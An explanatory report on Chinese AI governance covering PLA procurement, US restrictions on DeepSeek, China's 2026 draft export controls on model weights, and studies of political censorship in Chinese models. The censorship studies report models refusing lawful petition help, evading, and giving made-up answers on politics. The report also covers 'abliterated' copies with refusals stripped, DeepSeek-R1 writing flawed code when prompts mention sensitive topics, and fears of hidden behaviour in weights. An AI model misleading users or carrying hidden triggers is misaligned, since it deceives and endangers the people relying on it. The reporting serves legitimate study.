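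Civilian universities also won contracts with clear military uses. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won fifteen and Tsinghua seven, including software that generates false targets for testing drones. Zhipu came out of Tsinghua, which still owns a small part of it, but a contract with the university is not evidence that the company did any of the work.

McFaul and colleagues are frank about the limits of their data:

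- They had no classified documents, so the most sensitive purchases are missing, and they do not claim that their sample is representative.
- They lacked a set of notices from January to April 2023.
- They used a broad definition of AI, which includes robotics, logistics systems and virtual reality. The total says little about language models.
- They used language models to extract the details and checked a subset by hand.
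- They did not classify the 1,222 organisations that won only one contract.

These gaps make trends difficult to measure. The number of notices from May to December rose from 1,039 in the first year to 1,249 in the second. The study reports this as a 16% increase, but its own counts give 20%. Comparison with CSET's previous study is even harder because that study used 343 notices from April to November 2020 and included purchases by state-owned defence companies, as CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning* explains.

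Tenders are the better source for what the PLA hopes to do with AI, though it can ask for far more than any supplier can build. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of tenders from the same two years and found requests for systems to support commanders' decisions, improve sensors and combine data. The PLA also asked for ways to track foreign news, predict social unrest and manipulate an adversary's perceptions, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*.

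### Military use of free weights

The PLA does not need DeepSeek's help to use DeepSeek's models, because a military contractor can download the weights like anyone else.

In an investigation republished by TechCentral, Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek models and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) counted dozens of procurement documents in six months that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek. The PLA's procurement platform posts about 25,000 notices a day, so dozens in six months are a very small share of the total.

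Private companies won most of the contracts that Cheung and Lau studied. Cheung and Lau's main example is Shanxi 100 Trust, which builds computing systems around Huawei processors and sells AI hardware to the military for tens of millions of yuan. That money goes to the hardware company, and DeepSeek may earn nothing from such a sale or not even know about it.

The state arms maker Norinco showed a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that can carry out combat support by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours to do the same. Reuters could not verify the claim.

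According to Cheung and Lau, experts at a PLA academy judged DeepSeek's R1 too large for small drones and found that the smaller V3 sometimes proposed overaggressive targeting. Other military researchers feared that open models could expose code, leak data or be manipulated by an adversary. Police forces have also begun to use DeepSeek, mostly to draft documents. More ambitious surveillance projects are still at the pilot stage.

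The US State Department told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to Chinese military and intelligence operations. An American official had earlier made a similar accusation and added that the company was helping the government get round chip controls, according to FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened*. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about military use. The accusation may rest on secret intelligence, but the tenders show only that the PLA wants the models. Evidence of willing support would be a contract with DeepSeek, for example, or proof that its engineers had adapted a model for the army.

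The same Reuters investigation reported that academics at a PLA university and seven defence-linked universities had filed 35 patent applications mentioning Nvidia's A100 chip, compared with 15 mentioning Huawei's Ascend. Few people would conclude from the A100 mentions that Nvidia willingly supports the Chinese military.

### Three American restrictions

The United States restricts Chinese developers through several separate measures, which newspapers tend to call "blacklists" without distinction. Their legal effects are quite different.

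| Measure | Department | Developers on it | Main legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Commerce | Zhipu (January 2025), BAAI (March 2025) | Suppliers need a licence to send them American technology covered by the export rules |
| List of Chinese military companies | Defense | Tencent (2025), Alibaba and Baidu (June 2026) | The Defense Department may not contract with them directly from June 30, 2026 |
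| Exclusion and removal order | Homeland Security | DeepSeek (July 2026) | Civilian agencies must remove its products and stop buying them |

None of these measures stops a private American user from downloading a Chinese model. The Entity List does the most direct harm to a developer, because it can cut off chips and software. Zhipu was added to the list over alleged military ties, according to The Biggish's *Zhipu AI IPO prospectus flags compliance burden from six Chinese AI regulations*. Zhipu still went public in Hong Kong a year after it was added, and raised billions of yuan.

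The Defense Department's list works mainly as a warning. The Straits Times' *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD of aiding China’s military* notes that the list has few immediate legal effects but that investors often expect harsher restrictions to follow. The June 2026 edition named 188 companies, up from about 130. In February, the department had posted an earlier version that included Alibaba and Baidu but withdrew it within minutes.

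The department said it added the two companies because of their affiliation with the industry ministry, MIIT, according to Mint's *Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are now US-designated military companies in a blacklist*. It argued that their commercial business supports China's defence industry, even without a direct relationship with the military. MIIT does have a defence role, including oversight of the seven defence-linked universities. But it also makes industrial policy for the whole technology sector, so the same reasoning could put almost any large Chinese technology company on the list.

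Mint describes military-civil fusion as a policy that mandates cooperation with the armed forces. McFaul and colleagues describe a policy closer to encouragement, with lower barriers for new bidders, subsidies for registered suppliers and thousands of organisations competing for small contracts. Companies that bid for these contracts seem to want the work. The policy alone does not establish that Alibaba or Baidu has done military work.

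Alibaba denied military ties and threatened legal action, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). Baidu had previously rejected such claims.

### The order against DeepSeek

On October 19, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made public an order that bars DeepSeek from civilian federal agencies. The secretary had signed it on July 24. The order also covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek's models, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). It does not cover agencies' national security systems, because other departments have authority over them.

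The legal basis is a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. American officials first used it in 2025, against the software company Acronis, as Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) explains. Agencies had 60 days from the signing to request an exception, and that period ended almost a month before the order became public. The secretary must review the order every year, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026).

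DHS gave two main reasons. The first is that DeepSeek collects personal information when people open an account and sends whatever they type to servers in China, where the government has wide powers to access company systems. Mint's *US bans DeepSeek AI from government systems* quotes the department's fear that this could produce "actionable intelligence" on Americans or government programmes. The second is that the models themselves may contain malware or other weaknesses. As evidence, DHS cited research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

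The first reason is strong for the app and DeepSeek's own API, but much weaker for a copy of the weights on an American server, which does not by itself send anything to China. To justify removing those copies, DHS has to rely on the second reason, but a flaw in a phone app is not evidence of malware in a model's weights. A cautious agency could still refuse to run the copies, because hidden behaviour in a large model is very hard to rule out.

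Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded that China opposed stretching the idea of national security and politicising technology and trade, and that it would protect its companies' rights, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems as rift*. She did not address the claims about data or malware in the remarks the article quotes.

The order probably changed little inside the agencies, because many had already blocked DeepSeek in early 2025. The Department of Agriculture told FedScoop that it had recorded only one attempt to open it since then. The order may affect contractors more. The regulation behind such orders, published in the eCFR, affects private organisations only where an order applies to federal contractors and subcontractors. American companies such as Snowflake and Vercel can continue to offer DeepSeek's models to private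 customers, but would have to leave them out of a version for a civilian agency.

### The duty to assist intelligence work

People who fear that Beijing could demand a developer's data usually cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they know about that work. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask them for necessary help.

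Critics read these articles as an order to hand over whatever an agency wants, including data about foreigners. Chinese officials reply that the law does not require companies to spy or install back doors. They can point to Article 8, which requires intelligence work to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals and organisations. The law does not specify how much help is "necessary" or how far the duty extends to data held abroad.

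The exact wording may matter less than what a company can do when it receives a request. A developer needs the CAC's approval to offer its chatbot and would find it very hard to fight the security services in court. Because of the secrecy clause, the lack of known requests to model developers is weak evidence of whether any have been made. ExecutiveGov reports that in September 2026 three US agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of Chinese distillation of American models. The agencies did not say that the state had ordered it.

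American developers also work for their military. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The combined maximum of $800 million exceeds the total value of the priced contracts in McFaul and colleagues' sample of Chinese award notices, although the department may spend less than the maximum and the sample leaves out secret contracts. The American deals are easier to trace to a developer because the department named the companies, while most of the evidence on DeepSeek concerns other firms that use its models.

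American law can also force companies to help with intelligence. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the government can order communications providers to assist in surveillance of foreigners abroad, and providers must keep the orders secret. The main difference is that a court supervises the programme and a company can challenge an order there. Yahoo did so in 2007, under an earlier law, and lost. To a user in a third country, both systems may seem to offer little protection.

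## A case of policy being made: open weights and model exports in 2026

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed extending the country's existing export restrictions to AI by requiring companies to get a licence before sending their most advanced models abroad. *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), a December 3 briefing by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, still describes the plan as a proposal.

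The table gives the main steps and the kind of evidence behind each.

| 2026 | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| May | A scholar proposes three tiers of control for open-source AI | Account published by the Supreme People's Court |
| From June | The commerce ministry discusses limits on foreign access with AI companies | Unnamed sources |
| July 16 | Moonshot launches Kimi K3 | Public release |
| July 17 | Xi Jinping endorses open source | Public speech |
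| July 27 | Moonshot publishes K3's weights | Files on Hugging Face |
| By September 10 | Zhipu releases GLM-5.3 in stages | Newsletter report |
| October 16 | The ministries publish the draft and require companies to register exports | Official announcement |

### Talks behind closed doors

The commerce ministry began the talks in June, and the NDRC, the state planning agency, also took part, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026). The companies included Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu.

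Most of what outsiders know about these meetings comes from a Reuters report of July 7, which relied on three unnamed people. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, a commentary by the Stanford scholar Graham Webster, quotes the report's main passages. Two of the people said the talks covered both closed and open models. Two said that officials had not settled the scope and that limits might apply only to future models. Reuters could not establish whether or when the limits would take effect.

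Officials also raised the harsher ideas of treating the theft or leak of model technology as an offence under the National Security Law of 2015 and restricting funding for AI start-ups, according to a summary by the risk consultancy RANE (2026). Neither idea is among the measures the ministries announced in October.

The October announcement confirms part of the Reuters account. The commerce ministry led the work and said it had listened to the main companies beforehand, according to the official questions and answers reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). It named no companies and gave no dates, so the list of participants still depends on Reuters's unnamed sources.

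The United States had just done something similar. On June 12 the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's most capable models, including Mythos 5, whose predecessor had found old flaws in widely used software. The timing suggests that Chinese officials were partly reacting to this, but no public evidence shows it.

### Kimi K3 arrives in the middle of the talks

On July 16, nine days after the Reuters report, Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day it had passed Anthropic's Fable 5 on a well-known ranking for front-end coding, a first for a Chinese model, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Xi endorsed open source at a conference in Shanghai the next day but also called for stronger safeguards against loss of control.

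Moonshot had not yet published K3's weights when Xi spoke. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that the company uploaded them on July 27, a day ahead of schedule. Officials already discussing limits on such models had eleven days to stop the upload, but they let it go ahead.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that officials did not consider the release of K3 an unacceptable risk. He offers several explanations:

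- Dissidents could use an open model to get round censorship, but they would still have to reach people through Chinese platforms, which check users' identities and monitor what they write.
- An attacker needs skills and computing power as well as a model, so a new release may add little to the threats China already faces.
- Chinese models still trail American ones, which gives officials time to see what goes wrong in the United States first.

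A senior engineer at Zhipu made a similar argument to Cheung and Wang. Most people lack the computing power to run the largest models at a dangerous scale, he said, and the United States, which does have it, already has better models. The argument is more convincing for hostile states than for criminals, who can rent servers for as long as an attack takes.

Cheung and Wang add that open weights also serve China's security. A ministry, bank or army unit that has the weights can run a model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut off its access. But a company could give the army the weights without publishing them, so security is a better reason for Beijing to want capable models inside China than to let everyone else have them.

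### Proposals for tiered control

For several years, Chinese scholars had been proposing rules that fell between full openness and a ban. At a roundtable held in May by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers. For basic open-source technology, developers would only have to file a notice. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Companies would in principle not publish core technology that affects national security, or would do so only within strict limits.

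Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a "negative list" of models whose weights nobody may publish. It would include any model that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in software.

Neither proposal was official policy, but in late July Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, explained the reasoning behind tiers to a general audience. Meanwhile, other state bodies sent different signals. The planning ministry linked open-source sharing to compliance systems, and a standards body began to draft rules on how companies release and reuse open models, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.

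Zhipu then released GLM-5.3 in stages, Concordia AI reported on September 10. In a staged release, a developer gives some users access first and widens it later, which leaves time to find dangerous uses before the weights are public and cannot be recalled. This is close to what supporters of tiers want, and Zhipu was reportedly one of the companies in the ministry's talks. The staging alone does not show that Zhipu was following official advice, because a staged release can also help a company sell access before free copies appear, and Moonshot had also left a gap before publishing K3's weights.

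### What the October draft covers

The ministries proposed adding AI models to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which they have revised repeatedly since 2001. They similarly added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026).

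The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. It would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists software that writes and disguises malicious code, and powerful agents for sensitive settings such as defence systems, among the banned technologies.

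The entry that matters most to developers is in the restricted group. It covers a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It is among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

Besides the weights, the entry covers unpublished versions saved during training, source code, the model's design, and methods for training it or running it faster.

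No Chinese model was thought to have reached the first threshold by October 20. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a fifth of that threshold, according to estimates cited in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 had passed the second threshold.

The parameter threshold covers these models, but a limit based only on computing power would miss most of China's largest models. To save computing power, many Chinese developers use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small part of the model works on each token. One Qwen3.8 model has 2.4 trillion parameters but, going by its name, uses only 95 billion at a time. Training takes roughly six calculations per active parameter for each token of text, so this model would reach 10²⁶ calculations only after about 175 trillion tokens.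 A model of the same size that used all its parameters would get there after about 7 trillion.

The third condition is much vaguer because the draft does not specify which ranking to use. Officials could, for example, cover DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash because it led OpenRouter's usage ranking, even though DeepSeek has no model above 2 trillion parameters.

The draft also restricts model exports based on training data. Chinese law gives special protection to "important data" and stricter protection to "core data", whose leak could do particularly serious harm to the country. Companies could not export models that are trained on core data and offered as a service. Models trained on important data would need a licence, unless the data is lawfully public or makes up at most 0.1% of the training data and meets further safety conditions. A company could therefore need a licence to send a model to a foreign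 customer even if the original data never left China.

### Which exports would need a licence

According to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, the commerce ministry's basic test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to another country. The same model could therefore need a licence for one kind of foreign business but not for another. The table applies the ministry's explanation to a model in the restricted group.

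| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, website or app | No export licence |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' devices | No export licence |
| Has already published the weights | Public technology is outside the controls |
| Publishes the weights of a new model | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
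| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

Because public technology is exempt, people who have already downloaded Kimi K3 can keep using it. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption also gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

Companies still need a licence for these exports, even if it is automatic. The ministry says that such exports could go ahead almost as soon as a company reports them, but it has not published the full procedure. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, sees the main question as whether the system will just add paperwork or give Beijing a new way to control open models. Concordia AI takes the first view, at least for now, and the headline of its October 29 brief said that the controls were "not the end of open weight".

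The details also favour some companies over others. Alibaba has its own cloud, so it could get automatic licences to run its models abroad. Moonshot relies on rented computing, and the ministry's examples of automatic licensing include only clouds and data centres that the Chinese company owns or runs. If officials read the examples strictly, Moonshot would need an ordinary Chinese licence to put a covered model on a rented foreign server, while the server's owner might need an American licence for the chips.

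### Registration, which already applies

Although the catalogue is not yet final, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry since October 16 before exporting any of the 40 technologies. The requirement also covers exports already under way. Companies must state who will receive the technology, what it is for and how much it is worth, according to 經濟通's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026).

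A company must register when it sells the technology abroad, licenses it for use there, or comes under a foreign owner or controller. The ministry can add other cases. Under the new catalogue, the rule on foreign owners would let the government use export law against a deal like Meta's purchase of Manus. The commerce ministry's review of that deal led to a security review by the NDRC, and the companies had to reverse the sale.

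It is less clear whether a company must register before it publishes new weights. An open licence lets people abroad use the technology, which seems to fit the rule on licensing. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which could mean open releases. But Akin wrote on November 20 that the range of activities requiring registration was still unsettled.

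### Safety or leverage

The commerce ministry says the controls will keep AI under human control and stop terrorists or other hostile groups from using it to attack important systems. The entries on malicious code fit this aim well.

The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues that the draft looks more like a tool for control and bargaining. It notes that the draft covers chip design, advanced packaging and software that lets different makers' chips work together, none of which is dangerous in the way malicious code is. Beijing would also let foreigners use Chinese models through an API, which keeps them dependent on a Chinese company, but would require a licence to hand over the model itself.

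The choice of chip technologies is good evidence for this view, but the size limits are weaker. President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety used the same figure of 10²⁶ calculations, and California's AI safety law uses it too. Regulators choose size because they can measure it before they know what a model can do.

Going by ChinaTalk and Colville, the list of AI technologies also omits models that could help someone make biological weapons, though it covers cyberattacks. Huang's proposal included these models, and their omission is hard to explain if safety was the main aim.

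Beijing may also want something to offer friendly countries. The ministry promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July, and that promise is more valuable if other countries have to wait for a licence.

### What each side wanted

The commerce ministry's draft would keep the underlying technology in China while letting companies sell services abroad, which seems to have been the ministry's aim. The NDRC's aims are less clear. It had intervened in the Manus case and reportedly joined the talks, but it was also promoting open models to developing countries.

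There is even less evidence about the CAC, which is not among the bodies that reportedly took part in the talks. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan argues that officials could use the existing tests for chatbots to deal with models capable of cyberattacks. However, those tests apply to public services in mainland China and give the CAC no obvious power over weights a company uploads to a foreign website, a gap that the export catalogue fills.

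No public account names a security or intelligence agency as a participant. The idea of using the National Security Law suggests that somebody in the talks shared such agencies' concerns, but a commerce official could have raised the idea.

The companies had different interests in open weights. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed and would lose little from limits on publishing weights. Zhipu needs openness more. Its product director, Li Zixuan, has said that American customers would not accept an API from a Chinese company, so it has to publish its models to enter that market. Chinese media reported in January that Alibaba was divided, with technical staff wanting to publish weights in full and managers caring more about API revenue.

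### Three readings of the episode

Between May and October, Chen, a scholar, proposed a tiered system at an official meeting, state media explained the idea, and the ministries then drafted rules that divide technology into free, licensed and prohibited exports. The draft is much less strict than Chen's proposal. He wanted security assessments for frontier models, while the ministries offered automatic licences for open releases. This difference suggests that the sequence may not have been a unified state's plan for directing its companies.

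The release of Kimi K3 is also hard to explain on this reading. In 2023, according to Sheehan, companies held back new models for three to six months while regulators wrote the chatbot rules. In 2026, Moonshot published K3, its best model, during the talks. A state with one clear policy might have allowed this because it had already decided to protect open releases, but then it would have had less reason to discuss limits on them with the companies.

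Bargaining explains the draft better. Officials reportedly considered punishing leaks and restricting funding, but then published rules that did neither. The exceptions match what the companies need, such as running models in their own data centres abroad and having chips made by foreign factories. But no document shows what any company asked for, and officials may have wanted the same exceptions because they also want Chinese models to succeed abroad.

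Commercial choice best explains which models became open. Alibaba kept Qwen3.7 closed and announced on July 19 that Qwen3.8 would be open, according to ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01*. In November, Alibaba went back to a closed model, while Tencent chose to open Hy4. The companies faced the same government, so a single official instruction cannot easily account for the differences. Officials could still have advised companies separately, and Xi's speech may have encouraged Alibaba's July decision.

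The readings are compatible if each applies to a different decision. Companies chose whether to publish a model, and the ministries consulted them before setting the terms for future exports. The state also kept the power to stop a release, which Thorbecke's *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* describes as the main message of the draft.

K3's release shows that Beijing was not blocking every frontier model from open release in the summer of 2026. A single release cannot show how often companies win concessions, or what officials would do after a serious attack carried out with a Chinese model. K3 was also easy to tolerate, because Moonshot's success was good publicity for China in the same week as Xi's speech.

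A better test will come when a company wants to publish a covered model that officials consider dangerous. According to a Reuters source cited in CNews' *Китай ограничит вывоз технологий* (2026), the government could approve the rules by the end of 2026. Even then, outsiders may not hear about a refusal, because a company that cannot get a licence can keep its model closed and cite business reasons.

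## Tests of what Chinese models say about politics

The CAC does not publish chatbots' scores on its registration tests, so outsiders have to question Chinese models directly to learn how they handle politics. A typical study asks several Chinese and non-Chinese models the same political questions in at least two languages. Because a model's answers vary, the researchers repeat each question and count how often each model refuses, leaves out the main facts or gives a false answer.

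A Chinese model's refusal rate means little unless researchers compare it with the rates of non-Chinese models on the same questions, because any model may refuse a question about a massacre or know nothing about an obscure dissident. Good studies also include harmless questions to identify models that refuse almost everything.

### Refusals and false answers in nine models

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (PNAS Nexus, 2026), Pan and Xu tested four Chinese and five American models with 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that censors had removed from social media. For most models, they asked all the questions in random order in each of 100 separate conversations, which produced 14,500 answers per model in each language.

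The table gives the results for questions in Chinese.

| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | 32% | No figure given |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% | 8% |
| American models | 0–3% | 6–10% (GPT models only) |

The ranking of the Chinese models depends on the measure. BaiChuan refused most often, but DeepSeek gave far more completely wrong answers. BaiChuan may look accurate partly because it refused to answer many of the questions it would have got wrong.

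Some of the wrong answers were made up. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology. Others did not address the main point of the question. When asked about internet censorship, a model replied that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law, without mentioning the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites.

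Thirty of the 145 questions covered less sensitive subjects, and the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on those. That counts against the idea that the Chinese models were simply worse. But three of the four Chinese models are from 2023, and Pan and Xu compiled the questions in June of that year, so the study is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

### The same petition in Beijing and abroad

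*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, written as if from an ordinary citizen. The versions of each request differed only in the names of the cities and the word for the government, so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Kimi, for example, provided a plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese, it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

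Each model received 216 political requests. The table shows how often the models refused in English.

| Setting of the request | Four Chinese models | Four American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

The Chinese models were Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. General caution cannot explain their results, because a model that was only cautious would treat a petition in Atlanta the same way as one in Shanghai.

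Liu and colleagues also made the more usual comparison between countries, with much weaker results. They tested whether Chinese models were especially reluctant to help with harmful political requests, compared with other harmful requests of similar severity. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18 points wider on the political requests. However, about a quarter of the ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four would produce a difference at least that large. The difference disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini. With so few models, a conclusion about "Chinese AI" depends heavily on which American models researchers choose for comparison.

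### Training data, tuning and filters

Political control can affect a chatbot's answers at three points. The developer selects the training data, which may lack facts that censors have removed from the Chinese web. The developer then tunes the model by rewarding some answers and penalising others, which can train it to refuse questions it could otherwise answer. Finally, the company that hosts the chatbot can add a filter that blocks questions or deletes answers without changing the model.

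When the German broadcaster DW asked DeepSeek in Chinese whether Taiwan is a sovereign state, the reply was that Taiwan has always been an inseparable part of China. That answer could have come from the training data, the tuning or the hosted service.

A filter often leaves traces, such as the messages that Chinese services return when they block a question. Censored Planet, a laboratory that studies internet censorship, has collected examples, including "Let's talk about a different topic" and an error code that mentions a content filter. DW received a full answer, so a simple block is unlikely, but a service can also add hidden instructions to a conversation.

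To rule out the developer's online service as the cause of an answer, a researcher can download the weights and run the model on a server outside China. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests open-weight Chinese models this way. CAISI warns in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that tests through the developer's own API may give different results.

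If a downloaded copy of a model still calls Taiwan an inseparable part of China, the cause is in the weights. The weights seem to be the cause in at least one DeepSeek model. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, cites research in which DeepSeek-V3 still followed official Chinese limits on Taiwan and the Tiananmen Square massacre when accessed through Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had no obvious reason to add those limits.

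Researchers cannot tell whether a model's political answers come from its training data or its tuning just by running the weights abroad, because both affect the same weights. They would need the base model, the version from before tuning, which some developers publish. If the base model continued texts for and against Taiwanese sovereignty equally readily, but the tuned model always gave Beijing's position, the tuning would be the likely cause.

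Outsiders have also modified the weights to stop models from refusing. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues report that such "abliterated" copies of DeepSeek still steered users towards official views. This remaining slant could come from either the data or some other part of the tuning.

The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, which works against foreign influence campaigns, funded *Guided Intelligence*. Colville and colleagues looked for what the Party calls "guidance of public opinion", which means choosing what people hear as well as hiding things from them. They tested models from ten companies, including some that other developers had built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of it, though a single guided answer is enough to fail that test. The study is qualitative, so it shows that the slant is widespread but not how often an ordinary user would meet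 it.

The difference between filters and weights matters most to foreign users. A company that runs its own copy of a Chinese model avoids the developer's filter but still gets whatever the developer trained into the weights.

### Does each new model follow the official line more closely?

Remler claims that ideological alignment with the Communist Party "is deepening with every new model". His main evidence comes from CAISI, which asked each model 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. CAISI then measured what percentage of the Party's talking points appeared in the answers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models scored between 1.4% and 3.6%.

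| DeepSeek model | Released | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | January 2025 | 9.3% | 0.9% |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | 25.7% | 15.9% |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | 12% | 5% |

Remler cites the sharp rise in scores from R1 to R1-0528 but not the lower scores for V3.1, which are reported in TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. V3.1 was newer than R1-0528, and CAISI judged it the best of the three models, but its score in Chinese was less than half that of R1-0528. DeepSeek's alignment therefore rose and then fell within seven months, which contradicts the claim about every new model.

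Remler also cites CAISI's scores for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, around 25% in Chinese, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, around 14%. CAISI tested one version of each, so these scores cannot show a trend at either company. They also can't be added to the DeepSeek series, because CAISI had expanded its set of questions and says the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. In December 2025, CAISI still described R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

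Other tests support part of the claim. The China Media Project (2025), which studies Chinese media and propaganda, cites data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai in which R1-0528 was also the most strictly controlled DeepSeek model up to that time. Pan and Xu found that ChatGLM, which came out before the generative AI rules took effect in August 2023, refused 10% of their questions, while the later Chinese models refused at least 32%. But ChatGLM also came from a university, which may explain its lower refusal rate, and DeepSeek in 2025 refused far fewer questions than BaiChuan had in 2023.

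The evidence on the newest models does not settle the question. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and GLM-5.2 in July but did not publish a political score for either. Liu and colleagues tested only one version of each recent model.

Remler has better support for his claim that political alignment affects more than answers about Chinese history. He cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned a subject the Party considers sensitive. This effect could easily be an accidental result of the tuning. Remler accepts that some alignment may emerge from the training data without anyone planning it, although he calls the behaviours "designed" in the same chapter.

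The think tank CEIAS found a similar spillover when it asked models about human rights, opposition or ethnic minorities in other countries. Some recited China's official positions, occasionally without mentioning the country in the question. Kimi did this in about one in three answers on sensitive subjects and DeepSeek in about one in four.

### Western models have political leanings too

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, American models also treated China differently, refusing 22.9% of requests set there and none set in a foreign democracy. That gap is more than a third as large as the Chinese models' gap, even though no American developer has to register with the CAC. One possible reason is that the American models classify political organising in China as dangerous for the user.

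According to the OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta often refuse to criticise authoritarian leaders such as Xi Jinping but readily criticise democratic ones. The OECD entry is an AI-generated summary of other research, so it deserves less weight than the research itself. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports that Claude and GPT refused questions about political figures more often in Chinese, and that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often in Russian.

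Tests need to distinguish censorship about China from general caution about politics, because the two can look alike. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) presented nineteen models with 50 factual claims critical of China, such as that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. Ten treated these claims much like other political content. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the claims about China (83%) than with harmless ones (70%), which suggests it was cautious about politics in general.

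So a Western model is a useful baseline but not a neutral one. This weakens any claim that Chinese models have an ideology while American ones have none. It affects the Beijing petition experiment much less, because that experiment compares each model with itself.

### What counts as a refusal

A test's result also depends on who or what scores the answers. Pan and Xu counted a response as a refusal if it was short and contained words such as "sorry" or "I cannot". This method agreed with human and AI judges more than 90% of the time, but it can miss a long, polite answer that avoids the question.

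When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, 23% of the political answers were evasive, compared with 2% in English. The gap in outright refusal rates between requests set in China and those set abroad was about 20 percentage points in Chinese, down from 62 in English. Counting evasive answers as well widened the gap in Chinese, but it was still smaller than in English.

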